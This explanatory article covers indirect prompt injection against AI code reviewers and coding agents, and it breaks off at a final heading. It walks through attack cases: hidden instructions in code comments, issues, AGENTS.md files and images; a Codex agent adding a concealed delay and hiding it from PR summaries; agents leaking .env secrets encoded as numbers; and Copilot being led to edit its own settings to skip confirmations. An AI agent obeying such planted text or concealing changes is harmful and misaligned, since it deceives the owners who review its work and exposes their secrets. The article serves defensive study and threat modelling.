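# Prompt injection through tool and retrieval context in AI code review and coding agents

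## How an AI code reviewer works and how outside text can steer it

In AI code review, a language model checks a proposed change to a program before it is added. The model reads the new code along with a good deal of surrounding text and writes comments, and some systems also approve or reject the change. A coding agent is a related system that uses a language model to read and write code and can call tools or run commands. Both work largely on text that their owners may not have written, such as code from contributors, bug reports from strangers and documents from elsewhere. Anyone who can write such text can show the model words that may change what it does. Steering a model through text that it reads as material for its task, rather than through the user's own request, is called indirect prompt injection.

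Simon Willison, a software developer, coined the term "prompt injection" in September 2022, when people had begun to build applications on the language model GPT-3. He named it after SQL injection, an attack in which a visitor types part of a database command into a web form and a program inserts it, unchecked, into its own command and runs the result. In February 2023 Kai Greshake and colleagues published *Not what you've signed up for*, the first paper on indirect prompt injection. In this form, the attacker puts text where an application will fetch it, such as a web page, instead of writing to the model directly. They showed the attack working against Bing's chat assistant and code-completion tools.

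### From pull request to verdict

Suppose a small web shop keeps its code on GitHub, a hosting service for software projects. The code and its full change history make up a repository. A volunteer who wants to add a search box makes a branch, which is a parallel copy of the code, and saves her edits there as commits, each with a short message. Then she opens a pull request (PR), a proposal to merge her branch (the head branch) into the owners' branch (the base branch). The title, description and commit messages are the PR metadata. Her search box works, but it builds a database query by pasting in whatever the shopper typed. This is a SQL injection flaw, which a reviewer should catch.

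By default, GitHub's AI reviewer, Copilot code review, starts only when someone assigns it to a PR. Owners can set it to run automatically when a PR opens, when a draft becomes a finished proposal, or after every new batch of commits, according to GitHub's documentation. In August 2026 GitHub extended automatic reviews to PRs from bots, including Copilot's own coding agent (*Copilot code review*, 2026). The volunteer may also be able to start the review herself, because someone outside the organisation with a Copilot licence can request one unless the owners have turned that option off.

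A language model on its own only continues a text. The harness is the software around it that assembles its input, offers it tools and carries out its tool calls. The input is called the context, and it includes all the text and any images that the model receives before it produces its next output. The context usually opens with the system prompt, which is the vendor's instructions on what to look for and how to report it. The harness then adds the diff (a listing of the lines that the PR adds and removes), the PR's title and description, and any custom instructions (files where a team writes down its conventions for AI tools). Labels and separators mark where these parts meet, but the model receives them as one continuous sequence, and language models do not reliably distinguish an owner's text from an outsider's.

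The custom instructions can also come from someone other than the owners. Until July 2026, Copilot read them from the base branch. GitHub (2026) announced that month that Copilot now reads them from the head branch, so that a team can try out new instructions before merging them. The change covers AGENTS.md, a file of standing rules for AI tools of any make, and "agent skills", which are instructions for particular tasks. As a result, whoever writes the branch can propose a change and, in the same PR, edit the instructions for reviewing it. By contrast, the approval system from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reads the policy on who must approve a change from the repository's default branch, according to Anthropic's *Claude Approvals*, so a PR cannot loosen the policy that applies to it.

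The diff alone often doesn't show whether a change is safe. Whether the search box is dangerous depends on what the shop's database function does with the query, and that function may be in a file the volunteer never touched. So the model outputs a structured request with the name of a tool and the path of the file. The harness recognises this as a tool call, opens the file, adds its contents to the context and runs the model again on the longer text. The loop repeats until the model produces a review instead of another request. Copilot's reviewer moved to this kind of design in March 2026, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review now runs on an agentic architecture* (2026). Its reviews run on GitHub Actions, the company's system for CI pipelines, which are automated jobs that build, test and review code whenever a repository changes.

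The reviewer can also read material outside the repository's files. According to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, it reads the issues (bug reports and requests) and other PRs that a PR links to, which helps it notice code that looks reasonable but does not do what the project asked for. In June, GitHub (2026) previewed support for context servers, which are programs that supply tools and data to a model, usually over the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The reviewer can use them to consult a team's issue tracker, documentation or incident records. Other systems use retrieval, in which the harness searches a document store and adds the best matches to the context.

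GitHub notes that Copilot is more likely to consult a context server when the PR description contains an identifier that points to that server, such as an issue key. The volunteer's description is therefore part of the context and also influences what else is added to it. A firewall, on by default since July 2026, restricts the reviewer's network access during a review, but it does not yet work on machines that customers run themselves.

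Some AI code review tools run several reviewers on the same change and filter their findings before publishing comments. Copilot's cheapest setting, Lite, uses four reviewers and publishes a comment only when enough of them flag the same issue, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026). Balanced uses three reviewers and another that checks their findings. Max, the newest and most thorough setting, uses eight reviewers across three models and also has a checker. In one of GitHub's examples, a reviewer warned that an app could crash when a product was missing, but another file already handled missing products, which gave Copilot a reason to drop the warning. Anthropic's Code Review works similarly. According to Anthropic, several agents each look for a different class of issue, and a verification step then filters out false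 alarms.

A committee of reviewers protects against one member's random mistake, but it may protect less well against a misleading sentence in the diff, because every member reads that sentence.

The harness posts the surviving findings as comments on the lines concerned. Copilot also posts an overview comment with an assessment of whether the PR is ready to approve. In the search box example, the reviewer should comment on the line that builds the query. Posting no comment would be a failure here, but reviews without comments are common. GitHub reported in March 2026 that Copilot made no comments in 29% of its reviews, arguing that silence is better than noise. Some of those reviews will have missed real issues. GitHub estimates that Max caught 67% of the issues in its tests at a median cost of $7.90 a review, Balanced 61% at $1.18, and Lite 57% at $0.19.

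Those rates are for ordinary development work. An owner cannot tell from a clean review whether the code was sound, the reviewer missed a problem, or outside text persuaded it not to report one. GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026) introduced a feature, available since November, that lets owners look up which skills, context servers and custom instructions Copilot reported as sources for a comment. This helps owners investigate strange comments, but there is no such entry for a finding that never became a comment.

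### Two ways to steer a model, and two harms

Untrusted text is anything in the context that someone other than the system's owner or user could have written. An injected instruction is untrusted text that directs the model to do something. Suppose the volunteer's code contains a comment (a note for readers of the code that the computer skips when running the program) asking AI reviewers to write their findings in rhyme. A rhyming review would be harmless, but it would mean the model had followed an instruction from a stranger, not the owner.

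A false assurance is untrusted text that falsely claims code or an action is safe, but contains no instruction. Suppose a comment above a lookup function wrongly describes the incoming list as alphabetically sorted. The function uses a fast search that works only on sorted lists, so it will sometimes fail to find an entry that is there. A reviewer that accepts the comment as true will miss the bug.

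Commands and false assurances call for different defences. A request for rhyme looks out of place in a source file, so a filter that looks for commands could catch it. The remark about the sorted list looks like documentation. Most such remarks are true, and a reviewer that ignored them all would raise many pointless alarms. In the missing-product case, Copilot also dropped a warning after getting further information, but it was right to do so because that information was code that handled the problem. With a false assurance, the reviewer has only a claim that such code exists.

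The harm can also take two forms. In a missed vulnerability, the reviewer passes code that has a security flaw. In an unauthorised action, the system does something its owner never permitted, such as publishing a private file or running a destructive command. Injected instructions and false assurances can each lead to either form of harm.

| | Missed vulnerability | Unauthorised action |
|---|---|---|
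| Injected instruction | A comment in the search-box file directs AI reviewers to leave that file out. The flawed query gets no comment. | An issue linked to the PR contains an order to copy a private file into a public comment. The model makes the tool call and the harness carries it out. |
| False assurance | A comment describes the shopper's text as already checked elsewhere, which it is not. The reviewer drops its warning. | A setup note describes a script as a harmless formatter. A coding agent runs it, and the script deletes data that the agent had no permission to remove. |

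The right-hand column depends on what the harness allows. A reviewer that holds passwords or can run commands has many more actions to misuse than one that can only post comments. Approval is harder to classify because it depends on what the owners authorised. If they allowed the reviewer to approve changes, and a false comment leads it to approve the search box, the approval was permitted but made on bad grounds, and the harm is a missed vulnerability. If they had reserved that file for human approval and the system bypassed that restriction, the approval itself was unauthorised.

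### What now rests on the verdict

For most of GitHub's history, people approved code changes. According to GitHub's 2025 post *Code review in the age of AI*, when the company introduced the pull request in 2008, the merge button stayed inactive until at least one other developer had approved the change. The post argues that developers will always make the final decision.

On 1 September 2026, GitHub began letting Copilot submit approvals that count towards the number a repository requires before a merge, according to its *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The feature is in public preview and is off by default. Administrators can switch it on for an organisation or a single repository, and can choose which file paths Copilot may approve. If anyone pushes new commits after the approval, GitHub dismisses it, as it would a human reviewer's. Every review now also includes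 an approval assessment in its overview comment, but this assessment does not count as a required approval by itself.

Anthropic followed in November with Claude Ship, a set of agents for GitHub. The Tech Portal reported in *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026) that a change can go from PR to merged code without human involvement if the team has a suitable policy and turns on GitHub's automatic merging. Code Review only comments, while a separate part of the product, Claude Approvals, applies the team's policy and can submit the approving review. Claude Approvals is still in beta. Anthropic warns that a policy that lets Claude approve changes does not itself start a review, so Claude can approve an unreviewed change unless the team's policy requires a passed review. Anthropic recommends that teams start in a mode that only shows what the policy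 would decide.

Demand for these products comes from a shortage of human reviewers' time. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) reports that the median wait for a first review at the internet infrastructure company was often hours before it tried AI review. Coding agents have since added to the queue. They started more than 40% of the pull requests on GitHub in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to GitHub data reported in Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU*. Anthropic says that merges by the team behind Claude Code more than doubled between June and September, and that the proportion the team later had to undo dropped by over 40%. The Tech Portal points out that nobody outside the company has checked those figures.

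AI review has grown along with the code. By GitHub's count, Copilot accounted for more than one in five code reviews on GitHub by March 2026, and more than 12,000 organisations ran it automatically on every PR. Use of AI-assisted review rose by more than 90% in the year to September, according to @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは*, a Japanese account of GitHub's annual report. These numbers measure how often an AI reviewer reads a change, not how often its approval determines whether the change is merged.

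GitHub advises customers to check Copilot's feedback carefully and to add a human review. But many repositories enforce human review only by requiring one approval per PR. If the owners let Copilot's approval count, this rule no longer guarantees that a person other than the author has read the change.

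## Why language models confuse trusted and hostile text

A language model receives the owner's instructions and a stranger's text in the same form, and it can tell them apart only by patterns it learned in training. Before the model runs, a program called a tokeniser splits the context into tokens (words, pieces of words or punctuation marks) and replaces each with a number. The system prompt, the diff, the PR description and any file a tool has opened become one sequence of numbers. The model then predicts the next token, adds it to the sequence and repeats until it has written a review or a tool call.

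The harness marks where each part of the text came from by surrounding it with special tokens that show its role, such as system (the owner's standing instructions), user (requests), assistant (the model's replies) or tool (the results of tool calls). Many models have another role for the reasoning they write before an answer. An outsider normally can't type the real markers, because the harness inserts them. But the markers are tokens in the same sequence as the text they label, and nothing in the software prevents a command in the tool section from affecting what the model writes next.

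*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) traces these roles to a formatting trick. Early language models only continued text, so a model given a sum might reply with another sum instead of the answer. Users got answers by laying out the prompt like a script, with one label for the user and another for the assistant. Developers later turned the labels into dedicated tokens and used examples to train models to follow user text and treat tool text only as information. The model learns this ranking as a pattern in its training data, and it can fail to apply the ranking to text that differs from the examples.

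A language model can mistake data for instructions even without an attacker. In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) set up a simulated email client with Phi-3-medium. They asked the model to summarise emails and told it never to act on requests inside them. In one email, a colleague planning a team event asked the recipient to send back a confirmation, and the model sent one.

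### The comparison with SQL injection

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, which has a known fix called a parameterised query. In the volunteer's search box, which pastes the shopper's words into a database command, a programmer would put a placeholder where those words go, as in `SELECT * FROM products WHERE name = ?`, and have the program send the words to the database separately. The command is already fixed, so the database treats the words only as a value to compare with product names. If a shopper types a command to delete the product table, the database looks for a product with that name. This protection covers every possible input, including new attacks.

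A prompt has no equivalent of that question mark. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned in December 2025 that many security professionals wrongly assume the two problems are alike. A database engine handles instructions and data differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token. On this view, detecting attacks, training models to prefer the owner's instructions and highlighting which text is data are all attempts to impose a distinction on a technology that lacks it. Prompt injection may therefore never be fully fixed the way SQL injection was.

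David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that a less privileged attacker tricks into using its privileges. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that with a language model, owners can only make an attack less likely or less damaging. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he argues, it may be a poor use for a language model. According to the article, SQL injection attacks were first described in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on SQL without protecting themselves.

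### Measuring separation

Zverev and colleagues measure how badly a model confuses instructions with data. Their ideal score is the average difference between a model's outputs when the same request appears in its instructions and when it appears in its data. A model that joined the two inputs would score zero, because it would behave identically in both cases. Nobody can compute this average exactly, so they also devised a practical version.

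Each test item has a task, a passage of data and a probe, which is a short unrelated request with a predictable one-word answer. In one item, the task is to judge whether a passage about a product launch is positive or negative, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. If the word "murder" turns up in the output, the model has almost certainly answered the probe instead of treating it as part of the passage. The model runs once with the probe in the instruction slot and once with it in the data slot. The separation score is

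$$\text{separation} = \frac{\text{probes answered in the instruction slot but not in the data slot}}{\text{probes answered in the instruction slot}}$$

Suppose a model answers 8 of 10 probes when they are in the instruction slot. When the same 8 probes are in the data slot, it answers 6 and ignores 2. Its separation score is 2/8, or 25%. Its utility score, the share of all probes it answers in the instruction slot, is 8/10, or 80%. The separation score excludes the 2 probes the model couldn't answer in the instruction slot, because ignoring them in the data slot wouldn't show that it can separate data from instructions.

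On 9,160 such items, nine models from 2023 and 2024 scored between 13% (Phi-3-mini) and 73% (Gemma-2B) without special precautions. GPT-4 scored 21%. The test's design partly explains these low scores, because it put the instructions in the system message and the data in the user message, and developers train models to answer users. When the prompt labelled the data and told the model not to follow instructions in it, GPT-4 reached 95%, although it still answered hundreds of probes it should have ignored. GPT-4 had also helped write the test items, which may have given it an advantage.

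Further training improved separation in the seven open models more than better prompts did, raising the average from 37.5% to 95.5%, but it lowered average utility from 68% to 50%. Llama-2 became very good at ignoring misplaced requests, but it answered only 17% of properly placed ones, down from 83%. Greater capability did not improve separation by itself. GPT-4 initially scored lower than GPT-3.5, and Gemma-7B lower than Gemma-2B. Zverev and colleagues suspect that this is because stronger models are better at doing both tasks at once.

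### How models represent roles internally

Scores like these don't show why a model follows a command that came from a tool. The model might identify the source and follow the command anyway, or it might fail to identify the source. To find out, Ye and colleagues examined the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes each token. They wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in each of five role markers and trained a simple classifier, called a role probe, to identify the marker from those numbers. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only from differences that the markers caused.

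They then applied the classifier to a short conversation about gardening. With the correct markers in place, it rated the model's reasoning as 85% likely to be reasoning, on average. That figure was 83% when they removed all the markers and 85% when they labelled the entire conversation as user text. The writing style produced the same signal as the marker and overrode it when the two conflicted.

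The finding also held for user-style requests inside tool results, the case that matters most for coding agents. The researchers relabelled user-style text from 200 real conversations as tool output. In four open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, the text still registered as 76–88% user text and never as more than 20% tool text.

This trace also predicted whether an agent would follow an injected command. Ye and colleagues hid a command to upload a secret file in web pages that the agent had to summarise, and presented the command in 212 different ways. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent uploaded the file 2% of the time in the group where the command registered least as user text, and 70% of the time in the group where it registered most. Declaring that the text came from the user was often enough to make it register more strongly as user text.

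In another test, Ye and colleagues added text to hidden commands that imitated the style of the model's own reasoning. The commands alone succeeded in 0–2% of attempts against most of the models, but adding the forged reasoning raised the rate to 56–70%. In a related test with harmful chat requests, forged reasoning worked in 61% of attempts. The rate fell to 10% when another model reworded the reasoning to remove the style but keep the argument. Ye and colleagues conclude that models resist familiar attacks largely because they recognise the pattern, and do not reliably track where text came from. If so, a low success rate for a standard set of attacks is weak evidence that a model is safe against new ones.

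Researchers could not inspect the internals of the commercial models in these tests, so the evidence linking role traces to behaviour comes from the open models. A later paper, *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), adapted the method to a Qwen and a Gemma model to test whether such traces could help detect injections. It reports AUROC values between 0.63 and 0.82. AUROC measures how well a signal ranks one kind of case above another, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The test was exploratory and used text in user messages, not real tool results, but these figures suggest that the traces are useful for detecting injections, though not reliable.

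### Marking data inside the model

If role markers are too weak, one remedy is to mark every token. A model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. In an ordinary model, the word "delete" has the same embedding in the owner's instructions as in a stranger's code comment, and the model has to infer the difference from the surrounding text. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) changes the embedding itself. The software around the model labels each token as instruction or data, and the model rotates the embeddings of data tokens by 90 degrees, turning each pair of numbers (a, b) into (−b, a). An attacker who controls only the text cannot prevent the rotation.

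The researchers converted six models of 7 to 13 billion parameters in this way and trained them on about 52,000 ordinary tasks, with no attacks among them. They gave the same training to unmodified versions with separator tokens and a prompt that explained which part was data. ASIDE raised the separation score by 12 to 44 percentage points over those versions. Mistral 7B had the largest gain, but its utility score on the same test dropped from 45% to 25%. Utility changed much less in the other models.

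ASIDE also reduced the average attack success rate across the six models from 15.3% to 8.8% in a test that hides instructions in code snippets. The rate fell to 1.4% for Qwen3 8B but rose from 14.8% to 17.3% for Llama 2 13B. To check that the rotation was responsible, Zverev and colleagues gave the injected words ordinary instruction embeddings and changed nothing else. The model then followed the injected instructions almost twice as often. An earlier design, which adds a learned offset to data embeddings instead of rotating them, brought no consistent improvement.

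### Instructions that a coding agent should follow

ASIDE requires the software to identify in advance which text is data. This is easy in an email client, where the user's request is an instruction and every email is data. Zverev and colleagues assume that external files are data too.

A code repository mixes data with instructions that a coding agent should follow. Suppose the shop's owner asks an agent to add a search box and follow the project's conventions. The contribution guide tells contributors to run the formatter, write a test for each new function and put database code in a certain folder. A setup file gives the commands that install the libraries. Both files are outside text that the agent reads through a tool, but the agent should carry out their instructions. If the harness labels all files as data and the model never follows data, the agent will ignore the guide. But if the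 harness labels the guide as an instruction, anyone who can edit it can command the agent.

The guide can reasonably be treated as data that the owner's request authorises the agent to use, but the agent must still judge which of its lines fall within that request. An instruction to run a script before testing may be a routine step or an attack, and the wording can be the same in both cases. The harness can help by recording where a file came from, for example by trusting the guide on the default branch but not an edited copy in a stranger's PR. However, it cannot detect from that label alone whether someone has already slipped a malicious line into a trusted file.

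### Whether the weakness is permanent

The best evidence that the weakness is inherent is that models trained to resist it remain vulnerable. Forged reasoning succeeded against most of them in the agent test, and Ye and colleagues cite other work in which human attackers routinely reached a 100% success rate against models with near-perfect benchmark scores. These results are what we would expect from David C's argument that if training teaches a model to recognise attacks, there will always be another way to phrase one.

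ASIDE is the best evidence that the weakness can be reduced. It improved the separation of instructions from data without showing the model any attacks, which suggests that part of the weakness comes from a design choice that developers could change. Ye and colleagues do not treat the problem as hopeless either. They argue that a robust defence needs role boundaries that persist in the model's internal representations, and they propose role probes to check whether a defence has created them.

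Much of the disagreement is about what would count as a solution. A parameterised query stops every input from becoming a command. ASIDE guarantees that the mark is present, but the model still learns from examples what to do with it, and some attacks got through in most of the tests. Those tests used fixed attacks in single exchanges, not adaptive attacks, in which the attacker keeps revising the text in response to what the system does. So there is good evidence that architecture can reduce the weakness, but none yet that it can remove it. Nobody has proved that a full fix is impossible, and David C says only that one may never come. An owner choosing a reviewer today should plan for a model that can be misled.

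### Why false assurances are a separate problem

A model that perfectly separated instructions from data could still be misled by false assurances in the data. For example, a comment claiming that another service has already checked the shopper's text is data, and a reviewer should use data to reach its verdict. The reviewer can check the claim by reading the other service's code if it is in the repository. Otherwise, the reviewer has to decide how far to believe the comment, and the separation score doesn't measure that decision.

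Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, tested how far the surrounding text can shift a model's verdict when the code stays the same. They gave eight models 435 vulnerable C and C++ snippets with 435 benign counterparts, plus 2,212 vulnerable Java and Python snippets. They varied three cues in the text, which were the author's reputation, the framing of the task, and the result of an earlier check. Each cue had a reassuring and an alarming version, in two wordings. They mainly measured how much recall, the share of vulnerable snippets a model flags, differed between the reassuring and alarming versions.

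Framing had the largest effect, with an average gap of 33.2% of a model's normal recall, compared with 23.5% for earlier results and 18.4% for reputation. (For a model that normally catches 60% of flaws, a gap of 20 points is 33%.) A sentence about the benefits of correctly identifying safe code lowered recall on the C and C++ snippets by an average of 25 points. A warning about the harm from missing a flaw barely changed recall, perhaps because the models already associate the task with that risk.

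Reputation had less predictable effects. Most models flagged less code when the prompt attributed it to a principal security engineer than when it named a junior developer, but GPT 5.2 flagged more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 seemed almost unaffected on average because 12 of its verdicts on vulnerable C and C++ snippets changed in one direction and 15 in the other.

The cues mostly changed how readily a model called code vulnerable, rather than how well it could distinguish vulnerable code from safe code. Correct detections and false alarms rose and fell together. Under the security-engineer cue, GPT 5.2 correctly switched nine snippets from safe to vulnerable, but it identified the real flaw in only two of them. Some of these cues could be legitimate information, since a new developer's code may deserve a closer look, but a closer look should find more real flaws without an equal rise in false alarms.

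The models were also bad at telling vulnerable snippets from benign ones. About half of their warnings on the C and C++ set were correct, and half of that set was vulnerable, so they flagged benign code almost as often as vulnerable code. They could not open files beyond the snippet and had to explain each verdict in ten words or fewer. A reviewer that can investigate may depend less on such cues. Reputation shifted recall by 17 points for flaws that require reasoning about what the program does, and by 9 points for flaws with a recognisable pattern.

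Shahriar and colleagues then used these cues to attack a simulated review pipeline with forged PR metadata. The table shows the share of previously detected vulnerabilities that each model passed as safe under this attack. For the last column, the models also received a warning that the submitter might have written the surrounding text.

| Model | Reputation | Framing | Earlier checks | All three | All three, with warning |
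|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 | 22% | 77% | 67% | 97% | 69% |
| LLaMA 4 | 23% | 64% | 43% | 93% | 88% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 33% | 92% | 53% | 93% | 49% |
| Qwen3 Coder | 15% | 90% | 28% | 89% | 68% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 4% | 50% | 49% | 75% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8% | 25% | 6% | 45% | 6% |
| GPT 5.2 | 6% | 32% | 10% | 33% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23% | 33% | 17% | 16% | 25% |

The paper's headline figure of 97% is for LLaMA 3.3 alone. The three commercial models let through between 16% and 45% of the flaws under the combined attack, which is still a lot for a tool meant to keep flawed code from being merged. The warning helped Gemini and GPT considerably but made Claude slightly worse.

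The framing cue was a true remark that false alarms delay development, so neither a filter for false statements nor a filter for commands would have caught it. The list of earlier checks falsely claimed that the code had passed static analysis, in which a program checks code for defects by fixed rules without running it. A real pass from the CI pipeline would have been useful evidence, but this claim came from the contributor.

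## Listing what the model reads and who can write it

An owner needs a list of everything the model reads and who can write each part, to distinguish a contributor's claim from the CI pipeline's report.

The best starting point is a log of real runs. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*, a guide from a software security foundation, recommends logging the requests that a coding tool sends to the model's provider, or capturing them with a network proxy. OWASP gives this advice to help owners catch leaked secrets, but the same log lists the model's inputs. The owner gives each system a typical job, such as reviewing a PR or fixing an issue, and adds a row to the inventory for every separate source in the log. If a hosted reviewer doesn't expose its requests, the owner has to work from the vendor's documentation. Each row then needs four answers:

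- Who can write it? The entry should name the least trusted person who can, even if the owners write most of it.
- Does a human reviewer see the same content? To find out, the owner compares the logged text with the page that people read.
- Does it persist after the merge? Text aimed at a coding agent may do nothing during review and take effect months later.
- What can the model do after reading it? This covers every tool the model has for the rest of the session, including those the task doesn't need.

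The web shop from the earlier example now has a public repository and a public issue tracker. Its AI reviewer comments on PRs and can approve changes outside the payment code. Its coding agent fixes issues that the owner assigns to it, and it can run commands, use the internet and open PRs. A context server lets both systems search the shop's help desk, where customers write tickets.

| Input | Who can write it | Does a human reviewer see the same content? | Does it persist after the merge? | What the model can do after reading it |
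|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed code and its comments | Anyone who opens a PR | Yes, apart from invisible characters | Yes, in the code | Reviewer: comment, approve |
| PR metadata | The PR's author | No, the page hides some markup | Yes, on the PR page and in the commit history | Reviewer: comment, approve, search the help desk |
| Issues and their comments | Anyone with a GitHub account | No, the page hides some markup | Yes, even after someone closes the issue | Agent: run commands, go online, open PRs. Reviewer: comment, approve |
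| Instruction files | Owners, contributors on their own branches, and programs that run in the agent's workspace | Only if the file is in the PR | Yes, and later tasks read it | Both: everything their tools allow |
| Images | Anyone who opens a PR or an issue | Only if the reviewer opens the image, and the model may get a resized copy | Yes | Agent: run commands, go online, open PRs |
| Help-desk tickets | Any customer | No, tickets are not on GitHub | Yes, until staff delete them | Both: everything their tools allow |
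| The context server's tool descriptions | The server's operator | No | Yes, but the operator can change them at any time | Both: everything their tools allow |
| Dependencies (other people's code that the shop uses) and their documentation | Their maintainers | Rarely | Yes, until the shop changes version | Agent: run commands, go online, open PRs |
| Web pages, downloads and command output | Whoever controls the page or program | No | Only if the agent saves it | Agent: run commands, go online, open PRs |
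| The agent's settings and saved notes | The agent, and so anyone who can steer it | Only if they are in the PR | Yes | Agent: the same, perhaps with fewer confirmations |

The most worrying rows are those where strangers can write text that human reviewers don't see but a model that can run commands will read. Issues and help-desk tickets both fit. The help desk is easy to overlook because a customer can reach the coding agent through it without a GitHub account. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched GitHub for hidden text aimed at AI systems and found 39 attacks in issues but only four in PRs.

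### Checking the inventory for gaps

One log records only what the model read in one run, so the owner should also compare the inventory with a catalogue of known attacks. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) reviews 78 studies and catalogues 42 attack techniques, according to its abstract. It classifies each attack by how it arrives, what form it takes and how it spreads.

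Injected text can arrive through repository files, issues, PRs, documentation, web pages and the protocol that connects context servers. A first draft of the list is most likely to omit protocol attacks. Tool descriptions are part of the model's context, and a server's operator can change them after the owner has approved the server, which Maloyan and Namiot call a "rug pull". The protocol row can therefore become out of date without any change to the repository.

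The forms of injection are plain text, "semantic" attacks that work through meaning, and images, audio or video. False assurances, such as a misleading code comment or PR description, have no category of their own and fit best under semantic attacks.

An attack can also happen once, leave lasting changes, or copy itself elsewhere. In one vulnerability, which Microsoft fixed in August 2025, text in an issue or a code comment could lead GitHub's Copilot to edit its own settings file so that later tool calls ran without confirmation. The table's last row is there because of cases like this, where a file that an agent writes in one session can affect what it does in the next.

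The taxonomy also omits error messages and dependency changelogs, which OWASP includes and which an agent may read while fixing a problem. Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* (2026) describes a demonstration by Mozilla's 0DIN security team that used an error message. A repository's normal-looking setup instructions led the agent to a package that failed on first use, with an error message recommending an initialisation command. The command ran a script that fetched more commands from a DNS record the attacker controlled and executed them, giving the attacker remote access with the developer's privileges. The harmful commands were never in the repository, so an inventory of its files alone would have missed them.

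### What the 85% figure covers

Maloyan and Namiot report in their abstract that adaptive attacks succeed more than 85% of the time against state-of-the-art defences. The figure comes from earlier studies, which they did not replicate, and it is not the chance that an issue filed by a stranger will take over a coding agent. Their results table lists six injection detectors, with adaptive attack success rates from 78% to 93%, and only three exceed 85%. The rates originally reported for those detectors were all below 12%.

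So the figure covers detectors facing an attacker who can keep optimising the text until it evades detection. It doesn't cover defences that limit what a misled agent can do, or an attacker who gets only one try.

The paper's conclusion uses "85%+" differently, to mean the share of attacks that work on at least one major platform. By that measure, an attack that worked on one product and failed on all the others would count as a success. The abstract also gives 42 techniques and 18 defences, while the introduction gives 31 and 12. The paper is more useful as a checklist than as a source of success rates.

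### Instruction files

Coding agents trust instruction files such as AGENTS.md by design, and some tools have their own versions, such as CLAUDE.md and .cursorrules. Maloyan and Namiot describe tests called AIShellJack that put 314 different payloads into such files. Success rates ranged from 41% for attempts to gain lasting access to 84% for data theft.

A malicious library can also write these files. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test by the company's red team (staff who attack systems to find weaknesses) on OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The team wrote a malicious library and used it in a small program that printed a greeting. A developer then asked Codex to change the greeting. During the build, the library checked whether it was running inside a Codex environment and, if so, wrote its own AGENTS.md file.

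The new file contained instructions for Codex to add a five-minute delay to the program and not mention it in the PR's title or description. Codex did so and also added a code comment with a request for any AI summarising the PR to leave out the delay. The attack thus steered the coding agent and then targeted the next model to read the agent's work.

OpenAI acknowledged the report but concluded that the attack adds little risk beyond that of a compromised dependency, according to the summary on NVIDIA's page. NVIDIA agrees that the attacker must already be able to run code in the build environment. Such an attacker can already do serious damage, so OpenAI has a good case that the attack gives little new access. But the attack makes the damage harder to notice, because the unwanted change arrives in a PR from the team's own agent, under a description of what the developer asked for.

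This case also shows that checking PRs isn't enough. OWASP recommends explicit approval for any change to an instruction file, which would stop a contributor from making one unnoticed. But in NVIDIA's test, the library created the file in the agent's workspace, outside version control, so no PR needed to contain it. The owner would also have to watch the workspace for unexpected changes. NVIDIA recommends this, along with pinning each dependency to an exact version.

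### Images

Many models can read text in pictures, so an image can carry instructions too. *Ghostcommit* (2026), a post by the software vendor Hyrax, reports that the ASSET Research Group at the University of Missouri-Kansas City published an attack of this kind, called Ghostcommit, on 11 July 2026. The attack targeted a project's .env file, where developers often keep passwords and access keys.

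The group first tried a PR with a plain-text instruction to leak the file. Cyber Security News' *New Ghostcommit Attack Hides Malicious Prompts in Images to Exploit AI Agents* reports that two AI reviewers, Cursor Bugbot and CodeRabbit, flagged it as high severity. The researchers then split the attack between an AGENTS.md file, which contained a harmless-looking convention about calculating a build constant from an image, and the image, which contained the harmful instructions. A reviewer that reads only text would see the convention and the image's filename, neither of which looks dangerous.

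Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) explains that the attack takes effect after the merge, when a developer asks the coding agent for something unrelated. The agent opens the image and follows its instructions, reading the .env file and writing its contents into the new code as a list of whole numbers. Anyone who can read the public commit can turn the numbers back into text. Hyrax (2026) reports that in one run, Cursor with a Claude Sonnet model produced a list of 311 numbers on its first attempt. It adds that secret scanners, which search code for exposed keys, do not decode such lists.

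The group tested eleven combinations of coding tool and model, and results for the same model differed between tools. Cursor leaked the whole file with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Composer-2 and GPT-5.5. Antigravity leaked it with Claude Sonnet, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Claude Code refused with all three models tested, including Sonnet 4.6.

Eleven combinations are too few to rank the products, and the results don't identify which part of Claude Code made the difference. It could have been the system prompt, the way the harness presents files and images, or something else. The results do show that an owner can't assume a model will be as safe in one harness as in another, so the inventory should record the harness and model together, and the owner should recheck the relevant rows when either changes.

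A person who opens an image may not see what the model receives. Trail of Bits, a security company, found that resizing an image can reveal text hidden in the original, according to Daily Security Review's *Image-Scaling Prompt Injection Exposes Hidden Risks in AI Systems*. Some services shrink images before passing them to the model, so an attacker can design an image for a particular service's resizing method. Trail of Bits recommends showing users the exact image the model will receive.

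### Text that people cannot see

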